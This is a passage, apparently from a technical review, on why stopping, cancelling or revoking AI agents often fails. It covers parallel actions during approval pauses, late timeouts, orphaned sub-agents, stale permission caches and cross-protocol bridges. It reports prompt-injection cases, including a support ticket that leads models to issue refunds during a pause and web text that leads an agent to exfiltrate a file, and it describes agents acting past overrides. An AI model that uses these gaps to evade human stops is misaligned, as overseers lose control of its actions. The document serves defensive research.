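A time limit can fail in much the same way. Suppose the refund run has a limit of 30 seconds. The framework reports a timeout when the limit expires, but a payment request is still in progress, and the provider pays four seconds later. If the company's software treats the timeout as a failed payment and tries again, the customer receives two refunds.

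Khan saw actions take effect after a timeout had been reported in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework. The tested releases of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so he set one in the surrounding program. The results for those two show what happens when a developer adds a limit in the usual way, not that a built-in control failed.

LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test. OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled asynchronous tools cleanly and did not allow a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt. This restriction prevents the company from relying on a limit that doesn't work, though a developer might find it inconvenient.

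CrewAI reported the timeout only after the overdue tool had finished and committed its change. The time limit therefore did not prevent the change, and the program waiting for an answer had to wait past its deadline.

### Results by framework

In the table, "yes" means that Khan observed the failure. Rejection has no separate column because it failed in every case where the pause failed. A rejection cannot prevent a parallel action that has already committed.

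| Framework | Parallel action during a pause | Repeat on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes for threads, no for asynchronous tasks | Yes, with an added limit |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes for threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes for threads, no for asynchronous tasks | Yes, with an added limit |
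| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes for threads, no for asynchronous tasks | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes for threads | No, but the report came after the effect |

Some frameworks avoided repeated actions and late effects after a timeout, so agent software can be built without those two failures. Cancellation was less reliable. Three frameworks cancelled asynchronous tasks cleanly, but all six let some kind of work finish after a cancellation. A company can't assume that all of a framework's controls work because one does. LlamaIndex Workflows, for example, handled resumption and timeouts correctly but let a worker finish after cancellation.

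Khan considers the parallel leak the most serious failure, because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval when the action is irreversible. He says the damage from a cancellation orphan or a late timeout is limited to the one effect in progress. In a multi-agent system, that could still mean one effect for every worker that was busy when the manager cancelled.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, software built for long-running business processes, which records each completed action and reconstructs an interrupted run from the record. Temporal did not repeat a completed action, even when he forced it to reconstruct the entire run, but the other failures remained. A parallel action committed while the run was waiting for approval, and an action that exceeded its time limit committed after the timeout was reported. A worker thread also finished its action after cancellation unless its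 tool regularly signalled to Temporal that it was still running, because Temporal delivers cancellations in reply to those signals.

Temporal's documentation describes its cancellations and timeouts accurately and does not suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others. Khan therefore does not count these results as broken expectations, although the refund in the manager's case would still go through.

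### How often does a real model trigger the parallel leak?

The test programs show what the frameworks allow, but when a model chooses the actions, a parallel leak also requires the model to request a consequential action together with another action. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. Among runs that used the consequential tool, GPT-4o called it alongside a lookup in 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash never did.

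The rates behind these averages vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o made parallel requests in 75% of runs on a cleanup task and in none on a transfer task, while Claude made them in 34% of runs on the transfer task and in none on the cleanup task. A company that tested a model on only one kind of task could easily miss the problem in another.

The service used to reach a model also affected the results. Khan first reached Llama 3.3 70B through an intermediary service and found almost no parallel requests. The model also made none in a control task with only harmless tools, so the low rate was not evidence of caution. Through another provider, the same model made parallel requests in 8% of the runs he could classify, and in 90% of those on the cleanup task.

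Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to produce a leak:

| Model | Runs in which the action went through during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

Whenever a model made the parallel request, the consequential action went through. This was close to inevitable, because Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The runs therefore measure how often the models made such requests on these tasks. GPT-4o produced similar rates with two other frameworks, 40% with LlamaIndex Workflows and 48% with LangGraph.js.

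None of these models is among the strongest available today, so Khan's figures can't show whether newer models make parallel requests more or less often. Newer models might make them more often because they can handle more work at once, or less often if their developers have trained them to take consequential actions separately.

Results were more reassuring on τ-bench, a benchmark that Khan did not write, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked up information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. In 71 turns that contained a consequential action, neither model combined it with a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns that contained any, while Claude never did. That combination is more dangerous because approving or rejecting one action does not hold back the other.

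Whether a model requests actions in parallel seems to depend mostly on the task. Khan chose five tasks that each contained two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying a team, and GPT-4o requested both in parallel in all 500 runs. Paying a refund and writing to the customer would be a similar task. According to τ-bench's own solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions, although a model can take them one after the other.

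An attacker can also raise the rate. Khan tested a support ticket in which text from an outsider asked for a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 of those runs, the refund took effect while the approval pause was still in force.

### Evidence from ordinary use

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found thirteen reports from other people that directly described a failed control, all in the trackers for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six were about repeated work after a resume, five about parallel approval requests and two about cancellation. One LlamaIndex user reported that a cancelled workflow ran to completion, and Khan had seen the same result in testing.

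The evidence for the parallel leak is weaker. All five reports describe software that mishandled several approval requests at once, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Khan suggests that operators might not notice such an action, or might blame the tool. That is plausible, since a manager who rejects one refund has little reason to check whether another went through a moment earlier. The lack of reported cases is therefore hard to interpret.

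The parallel leak has been demonstrated, but none of these figures measures how often it or other control failures occur in production. That would require counting how many runs people paused, resumed or cancelled in ordinary use, and in how many of those a control failed. Khan selected the tasks for his live runs because they were likely to produce a leak, and those for the 500 parallel runs because each contained two independent actions. The τ-bench results cover two models and simulated customers. The public reports don't include the total number of attempts, because people rarely file a report when a cancellation works, and most of the reports come from the framework with the largest issue tracker.

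### What have the maintainers changed?

LangGraph's maintainers have fixed parts of the problem. LangChain's release announcement, *LangGraph v0.4*, describes a new way to answer several approval requests at once, for cases where parallel tools each need a decision. According to Khan, the maintainers also closed three bugs in the handling of parallel requests in January 2026. These changes help the right answer reach the right request, but they do not make a parallel action wait for an answer.

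A wider problem in LangGraph was still open in July. LangGraph does not store a separate identity for each request, so if one part of a workflow has two requests pending, answering one can make that part run again. A maintainer filed the issue, and the project lists it as an enhancement.

Khan reported another cause of repeated actions. LangGraph saves the results of completed work and the new state of the run separately and in no fixed order. If the program crashes between the two saves, it may repeat a completed action on one computer but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the repetition, and three proposed code changes would enforce a fixed order.

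He reports no response from the maintainers to the study as a whole, and he leaves them to judge which behaviours are bugs and which are design choices. LangGraph was the only framework whose documentation warned users of a difference between what its controls appear to do and what they actually do.

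## Why does withdrawing permission leave some agents able to act?

If cancelling the refund run fails, the billing agent still needs permission to pay, so the manager might reasonably withdraw that permission and rely on the tool gateway to refuse the agent's later requests. Some refunds could still go through because the gateway may be using an old copy of the permission, the agent may have been granted the same permission by someone else, or the payment provider may have already accepted refunds that no longer depend on the permission.

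### Gateways that keep an old permission

A gateway could check with the issuer before every request that a permission is still valid, but this takes many messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways by Liu and colleagues, checking every request took 600 messages per gateway, while the two methods that met all of the study's requirements took six and eight. If a gateway that checks every request can't reach the issuer, it can either refuse everything, which blocks legitimate work, or allow everything, which defeats the check. Many gateways therefore keep a copy of each permission, called a cache, and rely on the issuer to notify them of changes.

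In larger systems, the issuer may send the withdrawal through a receiver, a server that passes it on to the gateways it is responsible for. The table shows two withdrawals going through Liu and colleagues' six stages, one where everything works and one where the receiver can't reach one of its gateways.

| Stage | Every gateway reached | One gateway missed |
|---|---|---|
| C0: the issuer records the withdrawal | Yes | Yes |
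| C1: the issuer's system queues a signed message | Yes | Yes |
| C2: the receiver acknowledges the message | Yes | Yes |
| C3: the receiver stores the message | Yes | Yes |
| C4: every gateway refuses the permission and returns a receipt | Yes | No |
| C5: no effect under the permission commits during the observation period | Yes | No, if an agent uses the missed gateway |

Someone who can see only C0 to C3 has the same evidence in both cases. Whatever rule they use to interpret it, they must either report success for both withdrawals and be wrong about the second, or report it for neither and never confirm the first. Analyzing the same records more carefully doesn't help, because the missing fact is at the gateway.

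Liu and colleagues note that stronger assumptions would change this conclusion. For example, if every gateway refused all requests whenever it lost contact with its receiver, a missed order could not leave an old permission in use. But a network fault could then stop healthy agents too.

#### The test with 16 machines

An experiment to measure what a missed order allows used 16 rented cloud machines, eight of them as gateways. The others ran an identity server called Keycloak and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that sent requests, and a program that created the fault. Receiver A was responsible for four gateways and receiver B for the other four.

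Each round used the same 225 requests, which created either a file or a database entry. The researchers ended a session in Keycloak, which sent a signed withdrawal to both receivers, and then sent the requests under three conditions:

- **Normal delivery.** Both receivers passed the order on. The gateways refused all 225 requests.
- **Fault.** A network rule blocked only the connection from receiver B to its gateways. Receiver B still acknowledged and stored the order, but its gateways let through all 112 requests assigned to them, and every one took effect. The gateways under receiver A refused the other 113.
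- **Recovery.** The researchers removed the block. Receiver B passed the order on, and the gateways again refused everything.

Thirty rounds gave identical results, as did another thirty on a second set of 16 machines. The file and database services recorded the effects, so the count did not rely on the gateways' reports.

The researchers created the fault and assigned 112 of the 225 requests (49.8%) to receiver B's gateways before the test began, so that percentage doesn't estimate how often withdrawals fail in real companies. If receiver B had been responsible for one gateway instead of four, far fewer requests would have gone through. The experiment shows that a system can correctly record an order as delivered and stored while half its gateways don't apply it.

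The researchers had written the receivers and gateways themselves, so they repeated the test with a different program, Open Policy Agent, making the decisions. When they blocked updates to the part that controlled files, all 112 file requests took effect. This makes it less likely that a quirk in their own gateways explains the result, although they still wrote the connecting software and ran this version on one machine.

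#### What did a live agent do?

The 225 requests were fixed in advance, but a real agent reacts to what happens. Liu and colleagues therefore gave ten file and database tasks to an existing agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly weak model. They withdrew the agent's permission just after its first tool call finished, before it saw the result. They ran each task twice with normal delivery and twice with the fault.

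| | Normal delivery | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects committed | 0 | 145 |

The agent made eleven times as many calls under the fault, probably because an agent whose calls succeed has reason to continue, while one that keeps being refused soon gives up. The number of calls therefore depends partly on whether earlier calls succeeded. The comparison of effects, 145 against none, is more informative, but it also depends on the tasks. In two of the runs that continued under the fault, the agent made more calls without changing anything. Across 60 runs, including 20 in which it kept its permission, the agent passed the benchmark's check for correct completion only 4 times. A more capable agent might have committed more effects or fewer.

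#### Can the system repair a missed order?

Resending the order helps only if the sender can detect that it was not passed on. In another test, receiver B acknowledged a withdrawal but failed to pass it on, so Keycloak correctly recorded the message as delivered and did not resend it. Keycloak can also hold messages until a receiver requests them, and this worked when the researchers set it up that way from the start. However, this method would not have repaired the earlier failure, because Keycloak no longer held the acknowledged message for collection. A company would have to trigger repairs when a gateway's receipt is missing, or keep an independent log that gateways can read.

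Both approaches did well in the simulation. When the normal path to 20% of gateways was blocked, a method that combined direct messages with repairs by other gateways let through an average of 0.9 requests per gateway after the withdrawal, compared with 50.5 for a method in which gateways regularly read a log. However, the repairs needed more messages, and with half the paths blocked they exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance. The simulation used simplified models of each method, so the comparison may not hold for real products.

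Receipts from every gateway don't prove that no action took effect. Liu and colleagues tested simple rules on eight constructed cases, only one of which was a completed withdrawal. Treating a stored message as completion gave seven false reports of success. Treating a full set of receipts as completion gave five, including cases in which actions had taken effect despite the receipts. For example, a gateway that starts refusing refunds at 10:05 can return an accurate receipt even though the refunds it allowed at 10:04 still stand.

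### Agents that hold permission by more than one route

Suppose the order reaches every gateway. The company still has to decide which agents should lose their permission, and this is harder when agents pass permissions to one another. In the refund company, the permissions to pay might look like this:

- The company authorises the refund orchestrator, which authorises the billing agent.
- The company also authorises a support orchestrator, which authorises the same billing agent to compensate customers who complain.
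- The billing agent authorises an agent at a partner company to make some of the payments.

The billing agent gets its permission by two routes, one through each orchestrator. The partner's agent gets its permission from the billing agent, so it has the same two routes.

Now the manager withdraws the permission that the refund orchestrator gave to the billing agent. A simple system might follow the permissions downwards and stop every agent along the way, in this case the billing agent and the partner's agent. But both still have valid permission through the support orchestrator and should have kept working, so stopping them is over-revocation.

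The opposite error can occur if the support route doesn't exist. Withdrawing the same permission should then stop both agents. But if the company's system can track only its own agents, it stops the billing agent while the partner's agent continues to pay refunds without valid permission. This error is called under-revocation, and it leaves the override partial.

#### What VERA adds

*VERA*, a proposal by three researchers, two of whom also worked on the gateway tests, avoids both errors by asking which agents would lose their last route. In mathematical notation:

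**T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})**

G is the network of permissions, and e is the single permission that someone withdraws. reach(G) means all agents with at least one unbroken route from a trusted source, and the backslash means "except for". T is therefore every agent that had a route before the withdrawal and has none afterwards. T is empty when the support route is in place, but without that route it contains the billing agent and the partner's agent.

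The manager might be alarmed that the billing agent can still pay customers through the support route, even though her order to withdraw the permission worked as intended. Whether this is acceptable depends on why she intervened. If she only wants to end the refund run, the agent should keep its other work. If the agent is multiplying every payment by ten, she needs to withdraw all of its permissions, whoever granted them. *VERA* allows for stopping an agent entirely in some situations, such as after someone steals its key. An operator's screen should therefore distinguish "withdraw this permission" from "stop this agent", because the first may leave a faulty agent working.

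Withdrawing two permissions at once can also leave an agent able to act. Suppose a company responds to a security incident by withdrawing both the refund and support routes. If the system checks each withdrawal separately, it finds that the billing agent still has the other route both times. It therefore stops nothing, even though the agent has no route left. The system has to remove both permissions from the network first and then look for agents without a route. In tests on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random networks, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The researchers built those networks with many shared agents, so the percentage doesn't predict how often this would happen in real systems. The situation is still plausible, because companies are most likely to withdraw several permissions together in an emergency.

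To see whether agent frameworks produce such networks, the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph and recorded which agent passed permission to which. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of permission. The researchers then calculated how different methods would handle 1,960 single withdrawals. Stopping everything below the withdrawn permission was correct in 36% of cases. Looking only within one organisation was correct in 49%, and missed agents in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost its permission.

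The researchers wrote these workflows themselves, so shared agents may be less common in practice. They also examined code from 28 LangGraph applications written by other people. Of the 47 workflow diagrams they extracted, 31 contained a component that more than one other component could call. This suggests that shared agents are fairly common, although the diagrams show only which components can call which and don't record who holds which permissions.

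Working out T requires a complete record of the permissions, and a partner company may not want to trust another company's claim that its record is complete. Under *VERA*, the organisation that grants a permission signs it, and the organisation that receives it signs a list of every permission its agent has accepted. A partner can then check the result without contacting a central authority, and nobody can make a working agent look unauthorised by leaving out one of its routes. For a network of 2,000 agents, finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signatures took about half a second.

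The rule assumes that any one route is enough. If a payment needs approval from both orchestrators, losing either approval should stop it, and T would give the wrong answer. *VERA* also leaves delivery of the stop order to other systems. It can determine that the partner's agent should stop, but the partner's gateway must receive and enforce the order.

#### Why a list of current permissions isn't enough

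A company might keep a simple list of the agents that are allowed to pay and update it after each change. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a list isn't enough to withdraw permissions correctly. Suppose the company authorises an orchestrator, which authorises a billing agent. If the company then withdraws the orchestrator's permission, the billing agent should lose its permission too, unless the company had also authorised it directly. Before the withdrawal, the list is the same in both cases, so a system that stores only the list can't determine whether the billing agent should still be allowed to pay.

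Many different sets of authorisations can produce the same list of agents permitted to act, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a company authorises the first of ten agents in a chain, and each agent authorises the next. There are 45 possible shortcuts, in which the company or an agent also authorises an agent further down the chain. None of them changes who can act today, so 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different sets of authorisations produce the same list. But each shortcut can affect which agents keep permission after a future withdrawal.

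The necessary information takes little space to store. For a single permission, a system that doesn't allow withdrawals needs one bit for each agent, to record whether it is allowed. Under one common set of rules, a system that allows withdrawals needs about as many bits as the square of the number of agents. For 1,000 agents, this is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. But a system may never have recorded who gave each permission, or may have discarded that record because it made no difference at the time.

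Choi and colleagues also distinguish two rules for permissions whose source has disappeared. A cascading rule deletes them, while a persistent rule keeps them dormant and reactivates them if their source regains its permission. In the refund run, restoring the orchestrator's permission after a repair would, under the persistent rule, also restore the billing agent's, perhaps before anyone had repaired the billing agent. A manager would need to know which rule her system follows before lifting a stop.

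The researchers tested whether agents could keep track of permissions themselves. They asked models to update a short written record as permissions changed, and then to decide whether an action was still allowed after one more withdrawal. Questions came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and the model had to get both right.

| Model | Correct pairs using its own record | Correct pairs using an exact record |
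|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 57 of 96 | 94 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | 61 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact record always fitted within the length limit, but the models sometimes lost information they needed and sometimes answered wrongly from a record that was good enough. In a separate test, GPT-5.6, a stronger model, answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly from the full history. It answered none correctly from a short automatic summary, because the summaries for the two halves of each pair were identical.

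These results favour keeping the record in ordinary software outside the model, with a gateway that enforces it. In another test, Qwen3.6 attempted eight forbidden actions when the permission check was only advisory, and all eight took effect. In a separate set of runs with a binding check, it again made eight attempts, but none took effect. The binding check blocked the model's mistakes without improving its judgement. To do this, the check would need a current record, which a gateway with an outdated cache doesn't have.

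### Work that no longer needs the permission

A permission check can only stop work that has yet to pass it. Zhu and Wang's case of a remote worker that finishes a cancelled job also involves a reservation. In the refund run, it might happen like this:

1. At 10:00, the billing agent asks the payment provider to reserve 200 dollars for a refund. The provider checks the agent's permission and sets the money aside.
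2. The agent puts a message in a queue, asking a remote worker to complete the payment. The queue accepts the message.
3. At 10:01, the manager cancels the task and receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded.
4. She revokes the agent's token, the credential it uses to prove its identity.
5. The agent's process exits.
6. At 10:05, the worker reads the message and turns the reservation into a payment.

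Each of the manager's actions worked, but the provider had checked the permission at 10:00, and no rule required it to check again at 10:05. The worker uses its own credentials, so it needs neither the agent nor the agent's token.

Shutting down the worker would stop this refund, but it could also cause over-revocation, because the worker might be handling payments for the support team under a separate permission. If the worker is left running, it could complete the faulty refund under the support team's permission, and the withdrawn permission would in effect still apply. Zhu and Wang propose that a piece of work may continue only after a new decision that it has sufficient permission without the withdrawn one. The support team's payments would pass that test, and the queued refund should fail it.

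The provider also has to enforce the result at the last point where it can still refuse the payment. Zhu and Wang call this check a fence. They tested it on a simulated effect that an agent had scheduled before the stop. The effect went through in both runs that used only cancellation, and in the one run where the issuer withdrew the permission but the provider had no fence. With a fence, the provider rejected the effect in both runs, and also in runs with a restart and an outdated process. Zhu and Wang wrote the tests themselves and used no real provider, so the results support the design's logic but don't show how well it works in practice.

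Even this design can't make a withdrawal take effect instantly. A provider can accept a payment after the issuer has withdrawn the permission but before the provider's own fence is in place. Zhu and Wang's proposed certificate of quiescence, a signed statement that the old permission can cause no further effect, therefore has to account for every such payment. The manager's override would still come too late to stop the payment, but she would at least find out about it. If a provider offers no way to install a fence, inspect its pending work or make that work expire, she may never know whether a refund is still pending.

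### Why is cancellation only a request?

Agents often pass work to outside services through a shared protocol, which determines what a service is required to do when it receives a cancellation. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation "should" stop the work. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason, whereas "must" marks an obligation. The server may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished, or can't cancel that kind of work.

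Under the same rules, the server should not reply to a cancelled request, and the client (the program that made the request) should ignore any reply that arrives later. This prevents programs from acting on the results of cancelled requests. It also means the company's software may discard the confirmation if the payment went through just before the cancellation arrived.

For longer jobs, which follow separate rules, a server can answer a request with a task identifier, continue the work in the background and let the client check its progress. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and it may end as "completed" if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

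A client that keeps checking a task's status can therefore find out how the task ended. However, the rules allow the client to delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without waiting for a final status. A company that wants to know whether a refund was stopped should configure its software to keep checking. Even then, the status "cancelled" means only that the request ended before completion. If a task was supposed to pay 100 refunds and ended after 40, "cancelled" would be accurate even though 40 customers had the money.

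The server's software may also depend on the tool to stop itself. In the official C# software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a cancellation sends a signal to the tool doing the work. A tool that never checks for the signal keeps running, much like the worker threads that continued after cancellation in Khan's tests.

A2A doesn't guarantee that a cancellation between agents will succeed either. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* warns that cancellation is cooperative and that the agent may already have finished. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* tells developers to expect no more updates about a task after they cancel it, if the agent supports cancellation. It's easy to mistake a lack of updates for a lack of activity, so the manager still needs to check the payment account if she stops hearing about the refunds.

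A stricter protocol couldn't make every cancellation succeed, but it could require servers to report which effects they had already committed.

### How sub-agents become orphans

A cancellation names a task, and that task may have created others. A sub-agent becomes an orphan when the agent that started it has gone and nobody else is able to stop it. Suppose the refund orchestrator asks the partner's agent to pay 100 refunds:

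1. The partner's agent accepts the task and returns an identifier, which the orchestrator keeps only in its working memory.
2. The partner's agent starts two sub-agents, gives each its own credentials and assigns 50 refunds to each.
3. The manager shuts down the orchestrator, and the identifier disappears with it.
4. The two sub-agents continue to pay refunds. The company no longer has the identifier it needs to cancel the task.

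Saving the identifier somewhere else would prevent the last of these problems. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients store identifiers permanently so they can recover after a crash. Without the identifier, a client can't read, update or cancel a task, and those are the only task operations the protocol provides. A2A also has an operation for listing tasks, which could help a company find one it has lost.

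With the identifier, the manager can send a cancellation to the partner's agent, but the sub-agents may keep running. The Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules cover only the request and don't require the server to track down work it has passed to others. In A2A, the manager may not know that the sub-agents exist. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. This lets companies cooperate without exposing their internal systems, but it also means that only the partner can see everything its agent has started.

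Withdrawing the orchestrator's credentials wouldn't stop the sub-agents, since they have their own. Time limits on tasks may not stop them either. Under the Model Context Protocol, a task can have an unlimited lifetime. When a limited one expires, the server may mark the task as failed and delete its record, but the protocol doesn't require the work to stop then. Deleting the record could even make a sub-agent that is still running harder to find.

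An orchestrator can signal its sub-agents to shut down only while it is running and has their identifiers. If the manager kills the orchestrator first, as is natural when a fault appears, she may destroy the only list of those identifiers. She could instead withdraw its permission to start new tasks, copy the list, cancel each task and check how it ended, and only then shut the orchestrator down. If the fault is too serious to leave the orchestrator running that long, she will need a copy of the list that the company has kept elsewhere from the start.

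## How does an attack that crosses environments get past a control that sees only one?

The steps of a cross-environment attack fall in different environments, so no single environment's records show all of it. A manager may have the authority and controls to stop the attack but see no reason to use them, because the payment log, the mail log and the file log all look normal. This differs from the case of orphaned sub-agents, where she knows what she wants to stop but lacks the means.

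### Why can every local record look normal?

Suppose the refund company keeps its customers' bank details in a file store. The billing agent may read them because it needs them to pay refunds. The e-mail agent may write to outside addresses so that it can reach customers. A system-wide rule forbids sending bank details out by e-mail. The billing agent copies bank details from a customer file into a status note. The e-mail agent reads the note and includes the details in a message to an outsider.

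| Record | What it shows | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File store | The billing agent read a customer file | Only the billing agent may read customer files | Satisfied |
| Mail account | The e-mail agent sent a message | Only the e-mail agent may send messages | Satisfied |
| Both, joined through the note | Details from the file went out in the message | Bank details must never leave by e-mail | Broken |

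The general form is:

**L₁(r₁) and L₂(r₂) can both be true while W(r₁, r₂) is false.**

Here r₁ and r₂ are the records of two environments, L₁ and L₂ are their local rules, and W is a rule about the two environments together. W depends on a relation between the records, in this case whether the text in the message came from the file. Neither local rule covers that relation.

Checking one record more carefully may not help. If the mail gateway sees only the sender, the recipient and the time, it cannot distinguish a message containing bank details from one containing opening hours, so it has to refuse both or allow both. A gateway that reads the messages could detect account numbers by their format, but it could not recognise confidential information that has no distinctive format, such as which customers had complained.

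Two formal results show that this problem extends beyond e-mail. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach one alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities, two of which jointly produce the third. In the refund company, the ability to read bank details and the ability to send e-mail together make it possible to disclose those details. A review of what each capability leads to by itself would miss this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are safe on every input when each runs alone, but unsafe when they run together and can send each other numbers. These results rule out any general guarantee based on checking agents separately, but they don't show how often real combinations are dangerous.

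Such failures have occurred outside proofs. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case reported by Snyk Labs, a security research group. Text from an outside web page influenced an agent, which then read a local file through one tool server and sent its contents out through another. Each server worked as its developers intended, and neither was responsible for preventing the two actions from being combined.

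*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 by moving from a developer's computer through an internal AI tool to a permission for deploying software, and then to the service that signs transactions. An analyst quoted in the paper says the main weakness was in what the AI tool could do, for whom and with whose approval.

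### What information is lost at a boundary?

A later control could enforce the company's rule if the necessary information reached it. Four kinds of information often don't:

| Lost information | In the refund company | What the next control cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of data | Bank details reach the e-mail agent as ordinary text in a note | Whether the text came from a protected file |
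| Identity of the requester | All the agents use one company credential | Which agent or person made the request |
| The user's purpose | The manager wanted a progress report, but the gateway sees only a request to send a message | Whether the message serves her purpose |
| Link between records | The file store and the mail account number their events separately | Which file access led to which message |

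A signature can show who signed a claim, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) examines systems in which one agent must present proof of permission before another acts. If every path to an effect passes through a check, a condition called complete mediation, the check rejects every invalid proof. However, an attacker who controls a legitimate signer can sign a false claim that satisfies the policy. For example, if the refund company trusts its partner's signature, a compromised agent at the partner could falsely certify that a customer is owed a refund.

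The user's purpose is harder to preserve because it usually exists only as an instruction in ordinary language. A gateway can compare a recipient with a list, but it can't easily check whether "keep the auditor informed" covers a particular file. A company can make the purpose partly checkable by turning it into limits on tools, recipients and amounts before the work starts, but any part of the purpose that those limits don't express is still lost.

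### Why can a stop in one environment miss the others?

Suppose the manager notices a suspicious message and withdraws the e-mail agent's permission to send. The mail gateway enforces the order immediately. But that morning, the agent had used the company's cloud service to schedule a nightly job that sends customer reports to an outside address. The job runs under a cloud credential that the mail account doesn't control, so the override doesn't stop it. The mail log now shows no activity, and the manager could conclude that the problem is over.

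An agent's access can also outlast its session without an attacker. In a model of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Zheng and colleagues found a sequence in which an agent's session opened and closed but its credential stayed valid. The protocol recommends limiting how long credentials last, but it doesn't specify that closing a session revokes them.

Restricting one route may also leave others open. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *AGATE* that after a deployment restricted an agent's ability to run commands, the number of attack sequences that reached an effect through reading tools rose from 3 to 8. They did not test the same effects before and after the restriction, so the increase doesn't measure how much activity moved from one route to the other. In another deployment record, the monitoring system did not log an effect that appeared about 25 seconds after the tool had finished.

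### What did formal checks of connected protocols find?

Companies often connect protocols through a bridge, a component that carries information from one to the other. A bridge might turn a tool's output under MCP into a task for another agent under A2A. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proposes a principle called composition safety, under which each protocol's security properties should still hold when the protocols share infrastructure.

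They tested the principle in four steps:

1. They extracted the requirements from each protocol's documents and recorded whether each was mandatory, recommended or absent.
2. They turned the requirements into a formal model of the states a system can be in and the actions that change them. Actions by an attacker were separate from normal ones.
3. They joined two models with a bridge and wrote conditions that should always hold. For example, a fault in one protocol must not give an agent in the other more authority than it received, and every action by the bridge must appear in at least one protocol's audit trail.
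4. A program called a model checker explored the possible sequences of actions up to a fixed limit. When a condition failed, it returned the sequence that led to the failure.

Across five combinations, 20 of 21 conditions failed. In one failure, a request that needed the user's consent under one protocol could take effect through another protocol that had no consent step. All five conditions failed in the combination where one tool server passed requests to another, which Zheng and Zhang describe as the most widely deployed of the five.

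This failure rate doesn't mean that 95% of real systems are unsafe, because the researchers chose the conditions, and a protocol that doesn't mention bridges is unlikely to satisfy a rule about them. The models were also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. The failures found are real failures of those models, but conditions that held might fail in larger ones. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

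Zheng and colleagues extend this work to eight combinations. Their study shares its first two authors with *AgentRFC*, so it is not independent confirmation. It covers MCP, A2A and three other protocols: Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents; Agent Communication Protocol, another standard for communication between agents; and Agent Network Protocol, which verifies agents' identities.

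| Connected protocols | Conditions that failed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 7 of 9 | An agent gains more authority than it received |
| Two MCP servers in a chain | 5 of 7 | A client relies on a server that it has no means of checking |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 4 of 6 | Outside text leads to a change in local files |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 of 5 | The protocols' rules about authority conflict |
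| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 of 4 | A request avoids a consent step |
| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 3 of 4 | A verified agent passes on unsafe content |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 3 of 4 | A verified agent delegates too much authority |
| Two A2A systems | 2 of 4 | Authority grows as it passes between organisations |
| **Total** | **30 of 43** | |

The lower failure rate doesn't show that the protocols improved, because the new set of conditions included 12 positive controls, which check that the bridge itself does not create permissions or hide records.

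A failure can cross from MCP to A2A when a bridge connects them. A tool returns output that nobody has checked, the bridge passes it to A2A as part of a task, and the receiving agent obtains more authority than its original grant allowed. This increase in authority occurs only when the protocols are combined, because MCP leaves tool output unchecked and A2A does not limit delegation. Neither protocol's audit trail contains the whole sequence, because the bridge is outside both.

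The researchers also ran 80 tests on real software, but only nine concerned combinations, and those covered two of the eight pairs. Four of the nine inspected the software's code or data types without reproducing the failure. The evidence for the other six pairs comes only from models.

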